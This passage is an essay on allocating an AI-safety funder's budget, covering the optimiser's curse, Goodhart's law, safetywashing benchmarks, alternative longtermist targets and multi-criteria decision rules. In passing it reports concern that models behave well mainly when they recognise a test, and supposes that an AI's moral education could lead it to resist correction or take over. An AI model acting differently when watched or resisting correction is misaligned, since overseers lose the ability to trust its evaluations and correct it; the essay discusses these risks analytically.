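The estimate of 29,000 QARYs per $1 million was for one social event at one conference, and it does not hold for the funder's whole $30 million. The hundredth event would mostly reach people who had been to the others. Applying the estimate to the full budget gives an implausible 870,000 years of research from about 5,800 events.

A score is therefore a poor guide to a large budget unless the funder knows how it changes with the amount spent. Suppose that spending $x million on alignment research averts 2√x microdooms, and spending $y million on concentrated power averts √y. Alignment gives twice as much for any given sum, but both have diminishing returns. The best split is the one at which another dollar would do equal good in either place:

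1/√x = 1/(2√y), so x = 4y

The funder should put 80% of the budget into alignment and 20% into work on concentrated power. With $30 million, a split of $24 million and $6 million would avert 12.2 microdooms. Giving everything to alignment would avert 11.0.

The same rule can lead to a very different allocation once we count other funders' money. If they have already spent $200 million on alignment and nothing on concentrated power, our funder should give the whole $30 million to concentrated power. That averts 5.5 microdooms, compared with 2.0 from adding it to alignment. The score and the curves are the same as before, but other funders have already spent the first alignment dollars, which did the most good.

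People, unlike dollars, aren't interchangeable. One version of the microdoom model assumes that a tenth of researchers do 90% of the good. It estimates that a researcher in the middle of the field averts 31 microdooms and one at the 90th percentile averts 269. Suppose researchers in a second field avert half as many at each percentile. Someone who would be in the middle of the first field but at the 90th percentile of the second should choose the second, where they would avert about 135 microdooms instead of 31. A funder who moved such people to the first field because it scores higher would lose most of that benefit.

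### The optimiser's curse

So far we have taken the scores as correct. Suppose instead that ten projects would each avert exactly 10 microdooms, and that the funder estimates each of them with a standard error of 5. No estimate is biased, and about two-thirds of them will fall between 5 and 15. But the highest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, so the winner's estimate averages:

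10 + 1.54 × 5 = 17.7

The funder will expect nearly 18 microdooms and get 10. With 100 projects to choose from, the winner's estimate would average 22.5.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. It shrinks when the options' true values differ, but more slowly than they first reported. According to their correction (Smith and Winkler, 2007), when three options have true values one standard error apart, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by an average of 0.54 standard errors, rather than the original 0.22. The chooser still picks the best option 73% of the time.

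Estimates of existential risk are much rougher than this. If each estimate has a 90% chance of being within a factor of ten of the truth, the highest-rated of ten equally good projects will typically look nearly nine times as good as it is.

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, points out that the curse inflates the forecast for the chosen option but doesn't mean that the optimiser chose badly. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the funder should still pick the highest one. The inflation becomes a problem when someone adds up the forecasts. Suppose the funder makes 20 choices, each between two grants that would both avert 10 microdooms, and every estimate has a standard error of 5. The estimates for the chosen grants will add up to about 256 microdooms, but those grants will avert 200. A funder who used the larger number to decide whether AI safety deserves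 more money than malaria nets would overestimate what the AI safety grants achieve.

The funder will also make worse choices when some estimates are rougher than others. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, the blogger titotal simulated an evaluator comparing 15 well-evidenced projects with 15 speculative ones. The projects' true value had the same average and spread in both groups, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative group. A speculative project had the highest estimate 93% of the time. An evaluator who ignored the speculative projects saved nearly twice as many lives as one who always chose the speculative project with the highest estimate.

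### Correcting an estimate

The standard correction moves each estimate towards what we would have expected before seeing it. If true values have a mean of m and a standard deviation of s, and an estimate has a standard error of e, the corrected estimate is:

m + w × (estimate − m), where w = s²/(s² + e²)

Suppose projects of this kind avert 10 microdooms on average, with a standard deviation of 5. Project A has an estimate of 20 and a standard error of 10, so its weight is 25/125, or 0.2, and its corrected estimate is 12. Project B has an estimate of 15 and a standard error of 3, so its weight is 25/34, or 0.74, and its corrected estimate is about 13.7. The funder should choose B, even though A's original estimate was 5 microdooms higher.

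Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for this kind of adjustment in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He compared a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most of us would trust the second more. A beer-rating site he mentions gets this result by adding ten imaginary average reviews, of 3.66 each, to every beer. If we do the same for the restaurants, they score 3.97 and 4.70.

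Karnofsky was arguing partly against the view that charities working on extinction must be the best because any imaginable chance of success is worth so much. Suppose actions have an average value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and someone claims a value of X for theirs, with an error as large as X. The formula reduces the claim to X/(X² + 1). A claim of 10 becomes about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so more extravagant claims should move us less.

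This result depends on the bell curve, which makes an action with a true value of 1,000 practically impossible. If a few actions are thousands of times as good as a typical one, extreme estimates deserve much more weight, so someone who shares 80,000 Hours' view of how widely problems differ should correct less harshly. A defender of existential risk work can also apply the correction only to the part that is in doubt. Scepticism about grants is a reason to lower the estimate of how much a grant changes the risk, but not the estimate of how many people might live in the future.

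The choice of prior also matters when comparing AI safety grants. In the example above, A's corrected estimate was 12 because projects of its kind had a standard deviation of 5. If A belongs to a newer field with twice that standard deviation, its weight is 0.5 and its corrected estimate is 15, which puts it back above B. So the correction favours safe, well-studied projects only when speculative ones are harder to estimate without being more varied.

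Correcting for the curse is difficult because, as titotal notes, we see only the estimates, never the true effects, so we have to guess how much of the spread comes from error. Errors that several projects share make the curse smaller, and a funder who ignores this will correct too much. GiveWell relies on close scrutiny and specific discounts instead of a formal correction. For example, it multiplies the measured benefits of deworming by 0.13 because they rest almost entirely on follow-ups to a single experiment. A funder who made that discount and then applied the full formula might count the same doubt twice. A charity evaluator can at least run trials, but nobody can run a trial to find out whether an AI safety grant prevented a catastrophe.

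Choosing grants by intuition has the same problem. A gut feeling about a grant's value is also an estimate, usually with a larger error, so picking the grant that feels best also tends to select one whose value has been overestimated.

In a follow-up, GiveWell suggested requiring a minimum level of estimated cost-effectiveness and then giving more weight to the strength of the evidence than to the size of the estimate. The funder could also ask a second team to score the winner from scratch, without telling them the first result. For the ten identical projects, the second estimate would average 10, not 17.7, because its errors didn't affect which project won. This works only if the second team doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

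### When people work for the measure

The optimiser's curse can mislead a funder even if everyone else is honest and ignores the score. It is one part of a wider problem named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it for control. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four ways in which a proxy can diverge from its goal, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes them.

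Regressional Goodhart, the mildest form of Goodhart's law, happens because the proxy is imperfectly correlated with the goal. If a coach drafts basketball players by height alone, the tallest players will usually be worse than their height suggests. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) links this to the optimiser's curse, and the same kind of correction helps with both.

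Extremal Goodhart is harder to foresee. It happens when someone pushes a proxy so far that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. The funder with 5,800 social events is an example, because the model was based on the kind of event people actually hold.

In causal Goodhart, the proxy is correlated with the goal, but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Careful AI companies may publish longer safety reports than careless ones. If a funder pays a careless company to write longer reports, the reports will get longer but the company won't become more careful.

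Adversarial Goodhart happens when other people can gain by manipulating the score. Colonial officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rat tails, so rat catchers cut off the tails and released the rats to breed. Grant applicants have a milder form of the same incentive. If a funder pays for reductions in existential risk, a team that wants to study the reliability of medical software can add a page about extinction to its proposal. Karnofsky made a similar complaint about charities. If donors choose the highest estimate however weak its basis, a charity has reason to announce that it runs the most cost-effective kind of programme without publishing details that might lower the estimate.

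The harm from allocating money and people by one score depends partly on how often the score is very wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) studied how the link between a measure and a goal changes as someone optimises the measure harder. In the weak form of Goodhart's law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, and in the strong form it is harmful. They proved that the outcome depends on how likely very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, which is described by the tails of the gap's distribution.

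Suppose true values average 10 with a standard deviation of 5, and most estimates have a standard error of 5, but one estimate in 100 also contains a blunder that adds anything up to 1,000. A funder who picks the best-looking of ten projects will probably avoid the blunders and get a project worth about 15 on average. A funder who searches through 1,000 projects will almost certainly pick one whose estimate contains a blunder, and it will be worth about 10, hardly better than choosing at random. If the blunders were mostly in projects whose authors had overlooked a serious harm, the longer search would leave the funder worse off than choosing at random.

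### Benchmarks that track general ability

People in AI safety already work to improve many measures, such as scores on benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems. Funders and companies can cite a rising score as a sign of progress. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether benchmarks meant to test safety measure anything apart from how capable a system is.

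They took 12 tests of general knowledge and reasoning and found the weighted combination of scores that best separated the AI models. This combined score accounted for about 71% of the variation in chat models' test results. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on this measure of general capability.

Scores on two common tests of alignment with human preferences correlated strongly with capability. The correlation was 79% for MT-Bench, in which AI models grade answers to 80 multi-part questions, and 62% for Chatbot Arena, in which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. The alignment scores also rose with the computing power used in training. So a company could train a larger model, report a better alignment score and describe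 this as safety research, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing".

One possible objection to this result also supports the warning about proxies. A critic could say that the result isn't surprising, because people tend to vote for helpful answers and capable models give more helpful answers. Few researchers who worry about AI takeover would expect these votes to detect it, yet the word "alignment" covers both what the votes measure and the risk of takeover.

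A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability may still measure safety accurately, because more capable systems may really cause fewer accidents. The problem for a funder is that the improvement would have happened anyway. Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points during a grant, and growth in general capability would have raised it by 8 without the grant. The grant deserves credit for at most 2 points, but a funder who rewards the raw score credits it with all 10.

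Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability. They caution that a benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because it might measure something irrelevant. The funder could go further and reward only the improvement beyond what capability predicts. That would be a better proxy, but teams could gain by making their models look less capable on the general tests.

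The study used chat models from early 2024, such as Llama 3, so the exact correlations may have changed. Newer models may also behave well mainly when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research feared after testing a version of Claude. Their scores could then rise while their behaviour outside the test stays the same. This resembles adversarial Goodhart, except that no person needs to be cheating.

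### Would several measures be any better?

A defender of the single score can reply that a funder who uses several measures faces all of these problems too. The extra measures have their own errors, and applicants can also game them. If the funder adds the measures together with fixed weights, the result is another single score.

Whether more measures help depends on how the funder uses them. If the funder averages four independent estimates for each of the ten identical projects, all with a standard error of 5, the winner's score averages 13.8. That is much closer to the true value of 10 than the 17.7 from a single estimate. If a project's four estimates share half of their error variance, the winner's score averages 16.1, so the extra work gains little. If the funder instead backs the project with the highest of all 40 estimates, the winning figure averages 20.8, which is worse than using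 a single estimate. A committee can easily do this without meaning to, by praising one applicant for tractability and another for neglectedness.

Adding up measures also makes a score easier to game. If applicants can raise one of four measures by rewriting a paragraph, they will. Gaming is harder if a proposal must reach a minimum on every measure, or if one measure is difficult to fake, such as a record of companies adopting the team's earlier work. But strict minimums can exclude a new team with an excellent idea and no record.

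Noise and gaming are reasons for the funder to seek better evidence, but only weak reasons to abandon a single score. The stronger reason to use several measures is that a single score may omit something the funder cares about, such as the treatment of digital minds, and correcting errors in the score will not add what it omits.

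## Other targets for improving the long-term future

If existential risk leaves out something the funder cares about, the funder could choose a better single target. Several longtermists have proposed replacements. For each, we need to know which grants it would change and how the funder could tell after a few years whether those grants were working.

### Grand challenges

MacAskill and Assadi define grand challenges as events where our decisions could change the future's expected value by at least 0.1%. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives as examples the rights of digital beings, the governance of space, and the institutions in place while the world adjusts to AGI.

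Some losses that are too mild to count as existential catastrophes still meet this threshold. If there is a 2% chance of a law that would permanently reduce the future's value by 5%, the expected loss is 0.1%, so the law just qualifies. On Ord's estimates, nuclear war also just qualifies, provided that better decisions could remove the whole risk, while natural pandemics fall short by a factor of ten.

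One target is to delay lock-in until people can decide more wisely. Countries could limit the computing power that companies use to train AI, agree not to claim resources in space for a while, or write digital-rights treaties that expire unless renewed. Another target is a better outcome when lock-in does happen, for example one in which no single country or company controls AGI. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill also proposes work on collective decision-making and on AI that supports deliberation. A funder who follows maxipok might pay for some of this work to prevent a catastrophe, but wouldn't pay to make a slightly unfair treaty fair.

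The funder can check whether a treaty has a renewal clause and who signed it, but nobody can check the 0.1% figure, which also applies to the event rather than the grant. Suppose decisions about digital minds could change the future's expected value by 1%, and a grant has a 1 in 10,000 chance of making that difference. The grant is then worth one millionth of the future's expected value. A grant that cuts existential risk by 6 in 100,000 is worth about 60 times as much.

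So the threshold gives the funder a list of subjects, but not a way to choose between grants. If the funder ranks the grants by how much they change expected value, that is still a single measure, and Bostrom's complaint that "maximize expected good" gives no guidance applies to it.

### Good reflective governance

Owen Cotton-Barratt defends maxipok as a heuristic but would add a second target, "good reflective governance". He uses the term for a process that reasons well enough, and starts from good enough values, to reach something great eventually. He thinks a great future requires many correct decisions and that nobody will get nearly all of them right by luck, so almost all great futures must contain some process that reliably makes good decisions.

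He describes two limits on what we can aim for. The planning horizon, usually less than 20 years away, is as far ahead as we can sensibly prepare for specific events. The foresight horizon, perhaps a thousand years away and perhaps much closer, is the point beyond which we mostly can't predict the effects of our actions. We can predict further only when civilisation enters a stable basin, a state it won't leave. Extinction is one, which is why maxipok makes sense to people who care about the very distant future. Good reflective governance could be another, because people who make decisions well would take care that their successors did too.

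Suppose there is an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe and, if we avoid it, a 50% chance of reaching good reflective governance. If a great future requires both, its chance is 40%. Raising the chance of avoiding catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.5 points to that, while raising the chance of good governance by one point adds 0.8. Preventing catastrophe is still the better target if a one-point gain there takes less than five-eighths of the resources needed for a one-point gain in governance.

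Cotton-Barratt warns against trying to set up this kind of governance now, because we don't know what it requires. A thoughtful dictatorship that had overlooked something valuable might be just as stable. He is more worried about leaving out an ingredient than about including too many, since a good process could discard unnecessary ones. For now he favours preparation, such as encouraging honesty and cooperation and studying what good reflective governance would require.

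*AI strategy given the need for good reflection* would give priority to AI that negotiates on people's behalf, perhaps starting with minor deals, and to AI that helps people act wisely or make progress in philosophy. Rivals could trust a highly truthful AI as a witness because it could vouch for something without leaking confidential information. Personal assistants get the lowest priority of these because companies will build them anyway. The paper also expresses the hope that such tools will let large numbers of people act together, so that humanity doesn't hand control to a single superintelligent system before it has thought about what it wants.

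A more speculative idea is to align AI with what is good instead of with what people want. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the skill of moral reflection is simpler than human values, and so might be easier to instil. But he finds this approach scary because it might not fail gracefully. He is more interested in it as a backup. Developers would train AI to accept human correction, and also give it a moral education in case it took over anyway.

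His main concern is that the moral education might give the AI reasons to resist correction. Suppose the risk of takeover is 20%, and the backup would give a 10% chance of a good future after a takeover. If the backup leaves the risk unchanged, it adds two percentage points to the chance of a good future. If it raises the risk above about 22%, it does more harm than good.

The funder could test a negotiating system by checking whether both sides accept its deals and keep to them. But a system could pass that test while helping companies fix prices or officers plan a coup. The test measures coordination, which is only a proxy for good reflection.

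### Viatopia

In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) observes that companies are racing to build superintelligence while almost nobody has said what should come after it. The Forethought essay proposes aiming for "viatopia", an "intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future". People can aim for viatopia without agreeing on which future is best.

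MacAskill suggests that a viatopia would plausibly have very low existential risk, room for many moral views, many possible futures still open, and thoughtful ways of making big decisions. A follower of maxipok cares about the last three only to the extent that they prevent catastrophe. Someone aiming for viatopia would also fund work to stop one company from controlling AI, even if its leaders seemed decent and unlikely to ruin the future.

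Nobody can observe whether a society is "on track", so the funder would have to look at the separate conditions. The funder could count how many companies can build the most advanced AI, or check whether an important decision can still be reversed. It is harder to measure how thoughtful a decision was.

One reader replied that markets might serve as the target. Under this proposal, governments would stop any single superintelligence from dominating, tax activities that harm others, and leave the rest to trade. This target is easier to monitor, but a market can be efficient even when one person owns nearly everything, and digital minds that owned nothing would have no influence on it.

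### Reducing vast suffering

Another target is reducing the likelihood of futures that contain enormous suffering and the amount of suffering in them. Work that made such a future half as bad would count as a success by this standard, but it would count for nothing under maxipok if the future was an existential catastrophe either way.

A reader of *Beyond Existential Risk* doubted that these futures are likely, since beings whose lives were worse than nothing could choose to end them. The exception he took seriously was someone creating suffering to blackmail people who care about it. But farm animals can't choose to end their lives, and the owners of digital minds might not let them do so.

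These two dangers call for different AI work. For digital minds, the funder might support legal protections, including a way for a mind to stop an experience it finds unbearable, and then check whether companies provide that option. For blackmail, researchers could try to build AI systems that neither make threats nor reward them, and test the systems in simulated bargaining. Either project could be worthwhile even if it didn't reduce existential risk.

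People who want to reduce suffering differ in how much weight they give it relative to happiness. A future with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering is worth 50 if suffering counts ten times as much as happiness. If only suffering counts, that future is worth −5, and an empty universe would be better.

That conclusion came up in *Discussion Thread* (Tremlett, 2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. John Salter wrote that the far future looks negative on average, so reducing extinction risk makes things worse. Greg Colbourn asked why he wouldn't then try to increase the risk. Salter answered that doing so would be hard without breaking good rules such as not lying and not killing people.

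Those rules are good, but a target is dangerous as a sole guide if only outside rules forbid causing a catastrophe to achieve it. The funder could avoid this problem by trying to reduce suffering only in futures where people survive. It would then no longer have a single target, because it would have to protect survival for separate reasons.

### What citizens would pay for

The targets above are wider than existential risk or give it less weight. By contrast, Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that longtermists should ask governments only for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's cost with what citizens would be willing to pay for its benefits.

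Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Using Ord's estimates, they put the average American's risk of dying in one over the next decade at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They expect the measures they list against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters to cost less than $400 billion over the decade and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points.

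With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The measures therefore cut each American's risk by about 0.055 points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. The lowest figure that the US Department of Transportation uses for the value of saving a life is $7 million, which makes the benefit $1.27 trillion. If it arrives only after ten years, and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth:

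$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans already alive, so the measures are worth their cost even if future generations don't matter. The weak point is the estimate that the measures would reduce the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend it by imagining a huge number of worlds like ours and judging that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. A government could check afterwards whether agencies had carried out the measures and what they cost, but not whether the risk had fallen by that much.

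A government that put longtermism first would go much further than ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends. It might cut pensions and medical care, pay researchers to avoid slightly risky technologies, and keep people in sealed underground colonies. Voters would reject this. Shulman and Thornley claim that policies based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much.

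Whether they are right depends on how much more safety could be bought with spending that fails the test. Suppose the $400 billion cuts the risk by 0.5 points, which they think is a better estimate, and that existential risk falls in proportion. If another $4 trillion would cut the risk by only 0.1 points more, the ordinary policy achieves five-sixths of what the longtermist one would. If the $4 trillion would cut it by 0.6 points more, the ordinary policy achieves less than half as much as the longtermist one. The extra spending would still just fail the test, because it would cost about $667 billion for each 0.1 points and the limit is $646 billion.

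The cost-benefit standard gives full credit for preventing AI disasters from which humanity would recover, while a standard based on existential risk does not. But the proposal on digital minds would score almost nothing under the cost-benefit standard unless voters cared about digital minds. Shulman and Thornley answer that longtermists can try to persuade people to pay for things that mainly help later generations, such as refuges from which survivors could rebuild civilisation.

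Willingness to pay is still a single proxy, though government agencies already use it. It is less suitable for a private funder, who doesn't need a majority to agree. Shulman and Thornley expect AI safety and governance to cost at most $10 billion. If governments can be persuaded to spend that much, the funder's $30 million might do more good on problems that voters won't pay to solve.

### The Existential Choices debate

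From 17 to 23 March 2025, users of the Effective Altruism Forum debated whether the next person or dollar would do more good by reducing the chance of "our extinction" or by increasing the value of futures where we survive. "Our" covered all intelligent life originating on Earth, so an AI system that killed everyone and built its own civilisation would count as survival. A post in *Existential Choices Debate Week* pointed out that this definition counted most alignment work as improving futures where we survive, not as preventing extinction.

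William Kiely found the definition so far from common sense that he ignored it and voted for reducing extinction. Cotton-Barratt applied it and voted the other way, but said that existential risk from AI deserved the most attention. Two people could therefore agree that preventing an AI takeover mattered most and still vote on opposite sides. *Best of*, the Forum's round-up, shows the final vote as a chart without totals, though exact totals would have combined votes based on both readings.

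*Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025) brought several philosophers and grantmakers together to answer questions. Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher at Oxford, worried that changes to values and institutions would fade over time, while extinction is permanent. He asked whether the case for better futures depends on a lock-in happening soon. MacAskill agreed that it does, and said he thought lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he hadn't thought about it much.

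MacAskill also argued that work on better futures is more neglected than work on preventing catastrophe. He calculated that Americans would be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-percentage-point risk of a catastrophe that killed them all, so funding should grow as the danger becomes obvious. Hardly anyone would pay to ensure that people use distant star systems well. He admitted that work on better futures may look intractable, but so did work on AI takeover a decade ago, and his own scepticism about that turned out to be wrong. This precedent is a good reason to fund some exploration, but it is weaker evidence that the new field will succeed, because we tend to remember the unpromising fields that worked out.

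Christopher Clay and Toby Tremlett doubted that the government's dollar value for a life is much use for assessing extinction, since officials designed it for far smaller decisions. This is a fair objection to using it to value humanity's survival, but it applies less to Shulman and Thornley, whose measures lower each person's risk of dying by 0.055 percentage points over ten years. Economists base the value on what people will pay for a reduction of similar size, often around 0.01 percentage points in their risk of dying in a year. US agencies mainly infer it from the extra pay workers get for risky jobs.

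The forum user jackva thought the whole debate was a mistake, because few projects help with only one of the two goals and because talk of trading off extinction puts off potential allies. Most alignment research and treaties between great powers do help with both goals, but the funder's proposal on digital minds might greatly improve the future without helping to prevent extinction.

### Steering towards a contested goal

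Rival states can agree more easily to avoid a catastrophe than to adopt one another's values. Some of the wider targets are also easier to agree on. For example, countries that would never agree on who should own other star systems might all promise not to claim any for 30 years.

People find it harder to agree on which future is better. In the *Discussion Thread*, Tremlett wrote that he was uncomfortable doing more than making sure the future exists, because visions he would have accepted a century ago would probably seem bad to him now. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* criticises MacAskill for building a theory of value to fit moral intuitions that he and his collaborators already hold. It compares this to what the philosopher Karl Popper called historicism, the belief that a powerful enough method can settle questions that the people involved would otherwise have to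 work out for themselves.

Testing a moral theory against intuitions isn't a serious fault in itself, since almost everyone does it. It becomes serious if a funder uses the theory to set permanent rules for people whose intuitions differ. The objection is much weaker against a treaty that expires or tools that help people argue with each other.

Delay has risks too. Suppose that a law on digital minds would be permanent, and that governments have a 60% chance of getting it right today and an 80% chance in 20 years. If there is a 10% chance that a dictator decides first, with only a 20% chance of getting it right, waiting gives:

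0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74%

Waiting is better unless the chance that a dictator decides first is above one in three. A funder who wants to keep options open may therefore need to spend money on preventing a seizure of power in the meantime.

Cotton-Barratt complains that showing better actions exist doesn't show how to find them, and this is harder to answer. Suppose two projects would each change the future's value by the same amount, for better or worse. If the first has a 90% chance of making the future better, its expected benefit is 80% of that amount. If the second has only a 55% chance, its expected benefit is 10%. The second project would need eight times as large an effect to be as good as the first, and attempts to improve humanity's values may well be closer to the second.

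A funder aiming for viatopia at least has to consider several things, such as how low existential risk is and how many moral views can flourish, but these can conflict. The strong world government that ended bioterrorism would have reduced both existential risk and moral diversity, and the definition of viatopia doesn't settle how much moral diversity is worth giving up for lower risk.

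## Deciding with several measures instead of one

A funder who can't say how much moral diversity is worth giving up for safety may prefer to keep the two measures apart. Suppose three advisers score the three proposals, assuming that each would get the whole $30 million. The advisers disagree about what matters most. On the survival view, it is that AI doesn't kill us or take over. On the freedom view, it is that no small group ends up ruling everyone else. On the inclusive view, it is that all minds do well, including digital ones. These are their (invented) scores out of 10:

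| Proposal | Survival view | Freedom view | Inclusive view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Work against concentrated power | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Digital-minds policy | 0 | 5 | 9 |

Someone who holds only the survival view will pick alignment research, but a funder who takes all three views seriously needs a procedure for turning nine numbers into a decision.

### Weighted scores

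In multi-criteria scoring, the funder scores each option on each measure and gives each measure a weight. The funder then multiplies each score by its weight, adds up the results for each option, and ranks the options by their totals. With equal weights, work against concentrated power comes first with 5.33, and alignment and digital minds tie at 4.67. If the survival view gets a weight of 0.6 and the others get 0.2 each, alignment comes first with 6.8, followed by concentrated power with 4.8 and digital minds with 2.8.

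A much smaller change than that can alter the result. Suppose the other two views split equally whatever weight the survival view doesn't get. Digital-minds policy wins if the survival view's weight is below 20%, concentrated power wins between 20% and 40%, and alignment wins above 40%. A committee could easily move from 33% to 41% in one meeting. But the funder doesn't always need exact weights. If everyone agrees that each view deserves between 30% and 40%, concentrated power comes first or ties for first.

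The scale of the scores matters as much as the weights. Suppose the adviser with the inclusive view decides that a 10-point scale is too narrow, because there could be so many digital minds, and triples all three scores to 6, 12 and 27. With equal weights, the totals are now 18 for alignment, 24 for concentrated power and 32 for digital minds, so digital minds wins, even though the adviser's ranking and the ratios between the scores haven't changed. Multiplying the scores by 1.5 would also have made digital minds win.

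Adding up scores treats a point on one view as worth a fixed number of points on another. The weights and scales set this exchange rate, even if nobody meant to choose one. Tripling the inclusive view's scale has the same effect as giving it a weight of 60% and the others 20% each. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* warns that unless we can put different moral views on a common scale, the result of adding them up may depend only on the scales we happened to use.

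Even the choice of unit can implicitly set an exchange rate. Suppose the funder thinks a digital mind is equally likely to matter as much as a human being or a thousandth as much. If we count in human beings, a digital mind is worth about 0.5 of a human being on average. If we count in digital minds, a human being is worth either 1 or 1,000, which averages about 500, so a digital mind is worth about 0.002 of a human being. The two answers differ by a factor of about 250, although the funder's beliefs are the same.

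One remedy is to rescale each view's scores so that its highest-scoring proposal gets 1 and its lowest-scoring gets 0. Concentrated power then wins with 1.69, ahead of digital minds on 1.5 and alignment on 1, and tripling a view's scale no longer changes the result. But the result now depends on which proposals are on the list. Suppose a fourth team proposes a plan that scores 0 on the survival view, −7 on the freedom view and 2 on the inclusive view. Nobody would fund it, but its −7 widens the freedom view's range, which raises digital minds to 1.8 and puts it ahead of concentrated power. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) notes that methods like this can violate the principle that irrelevant alternatives shouldn't affect a choice.

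### Regret and robustness

Minimax regret needs no weights. An option's regret under a given view is the gap between its score and the best score any option gets under that view. The funder finds each option's largest regret and picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| Proposal | Survival view | Freedom view | Inclusive view | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 0 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
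| Work against concentrated power | 6 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| Digital-minds policy | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 |

Minimax regret therefore picks work against concentrated power. The rule suits a funder who has no idea how to weight the views and wants to avoid a choice that would be a serious mistake under even one of them. But it still depends on comparing points across views. If the inclusive view's scores triple, the largest regrets become 21, 15 and 10, and the rule picks work on digital minds instead.

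Adding a proposal can also change which of the existing ones minimax regret picks. If a new proposal scores 14 on the survival view and 0 on the others, concentrated power's largest regret rises from 6 to 10, while alignment's stays at 7. The new proposal's own largest regret is 9. Minimax regret therefore switches from concentrated power to alignment, although the scores for both are unchanged.

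A related rule, maximin, picks the option whose lowest score is highest. In the original table, it picks concentrated power again, with a lowest score of 4. Rethink Priorities points out that maximin lets very implausible views determine the choice. If the funder gives any credence to a view on which alignment research is monstrous, maximin counts that view's score as fully as any other. Minimax regret has the same weakness, since it also ignores how likely each view is to be right.

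Robust decision-making, which researchers at RAND helped develop, is more of a process than a rule. Analysts start with a plan and simulate how it would perform in many possible futures, without having to agree on how likely each future is. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, change the plan to deal with them and test it again. They end up with a plan that does acceptably well in a wide range of futures and a list of the conditions in which it would still fail.

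We can treat the three views as three possible futures. If "acceptable" means a score of at least 4, only the concentrated power proposal passes under every view. If it means at least 5, no proposal does, and digital minds comes closest by passing under two. So the pass mark partly determines which proposal is favored, as weights do in other methods.

The analysts could then revise the plan by giving each proposal $10 million. If benefits are proportional to spending, this split scores 4.67 on the survival view and 5 on each of the others. It would meet a minimum score of 4.5 under every view, which no single proposal would. The average score falls from 5.33 to 4.89, but the split avoids a very low score on any one view. The split's largest regret is also lower than concentrated power's (5.33 compared with 6), so analysts using minimax regret would choose concentrated power only if the whole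 budget had to go to one project.

### Separate limits for separate risks

Some decisions call for a separate limit on each measure instead of a combined score. The safety frameworks of the leading AI companies work this way. A company tests a new model for several dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carrying out cyberattacks, and compares each result with a separate threshold for that ability. A model that is harmless in biology still faces the same threshold in cybersecurity. The results determine which safeguards the company says it will put in place.

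OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has levels called High and Critical. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first OpenAI model that the company placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber abilities. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 shows how much judgement applying a threshold can require. Anthropic thought Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged it hadn't crossed the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons.

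Separate limits can reject the safer of two plans. Suppose a company allows at most a 1% risk of a major cyberattack and a 1% risk of a biological disaster. A plan that carries a 0.9% risk of each passes, although the two add up to 1.8%. A plan with a 1.1% risk of a cyberattack and a 0.1% risk of a biological disaster fails, although its total is 1.2%. Separate limits may still be sensible if different teams control the two risks or if nobody trusts the company to trade one against the other.

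A company can also change its limits. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy lets competition influence a decision from which the old thresholds had excluded it.

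The funder could use limits to reject a grant that is too likely to speed up dangerous research, however well it scores otherwise. But if all three proposals pass, the limits don't help the funder divide $30 million among them.

### Dividing the money between worldviews

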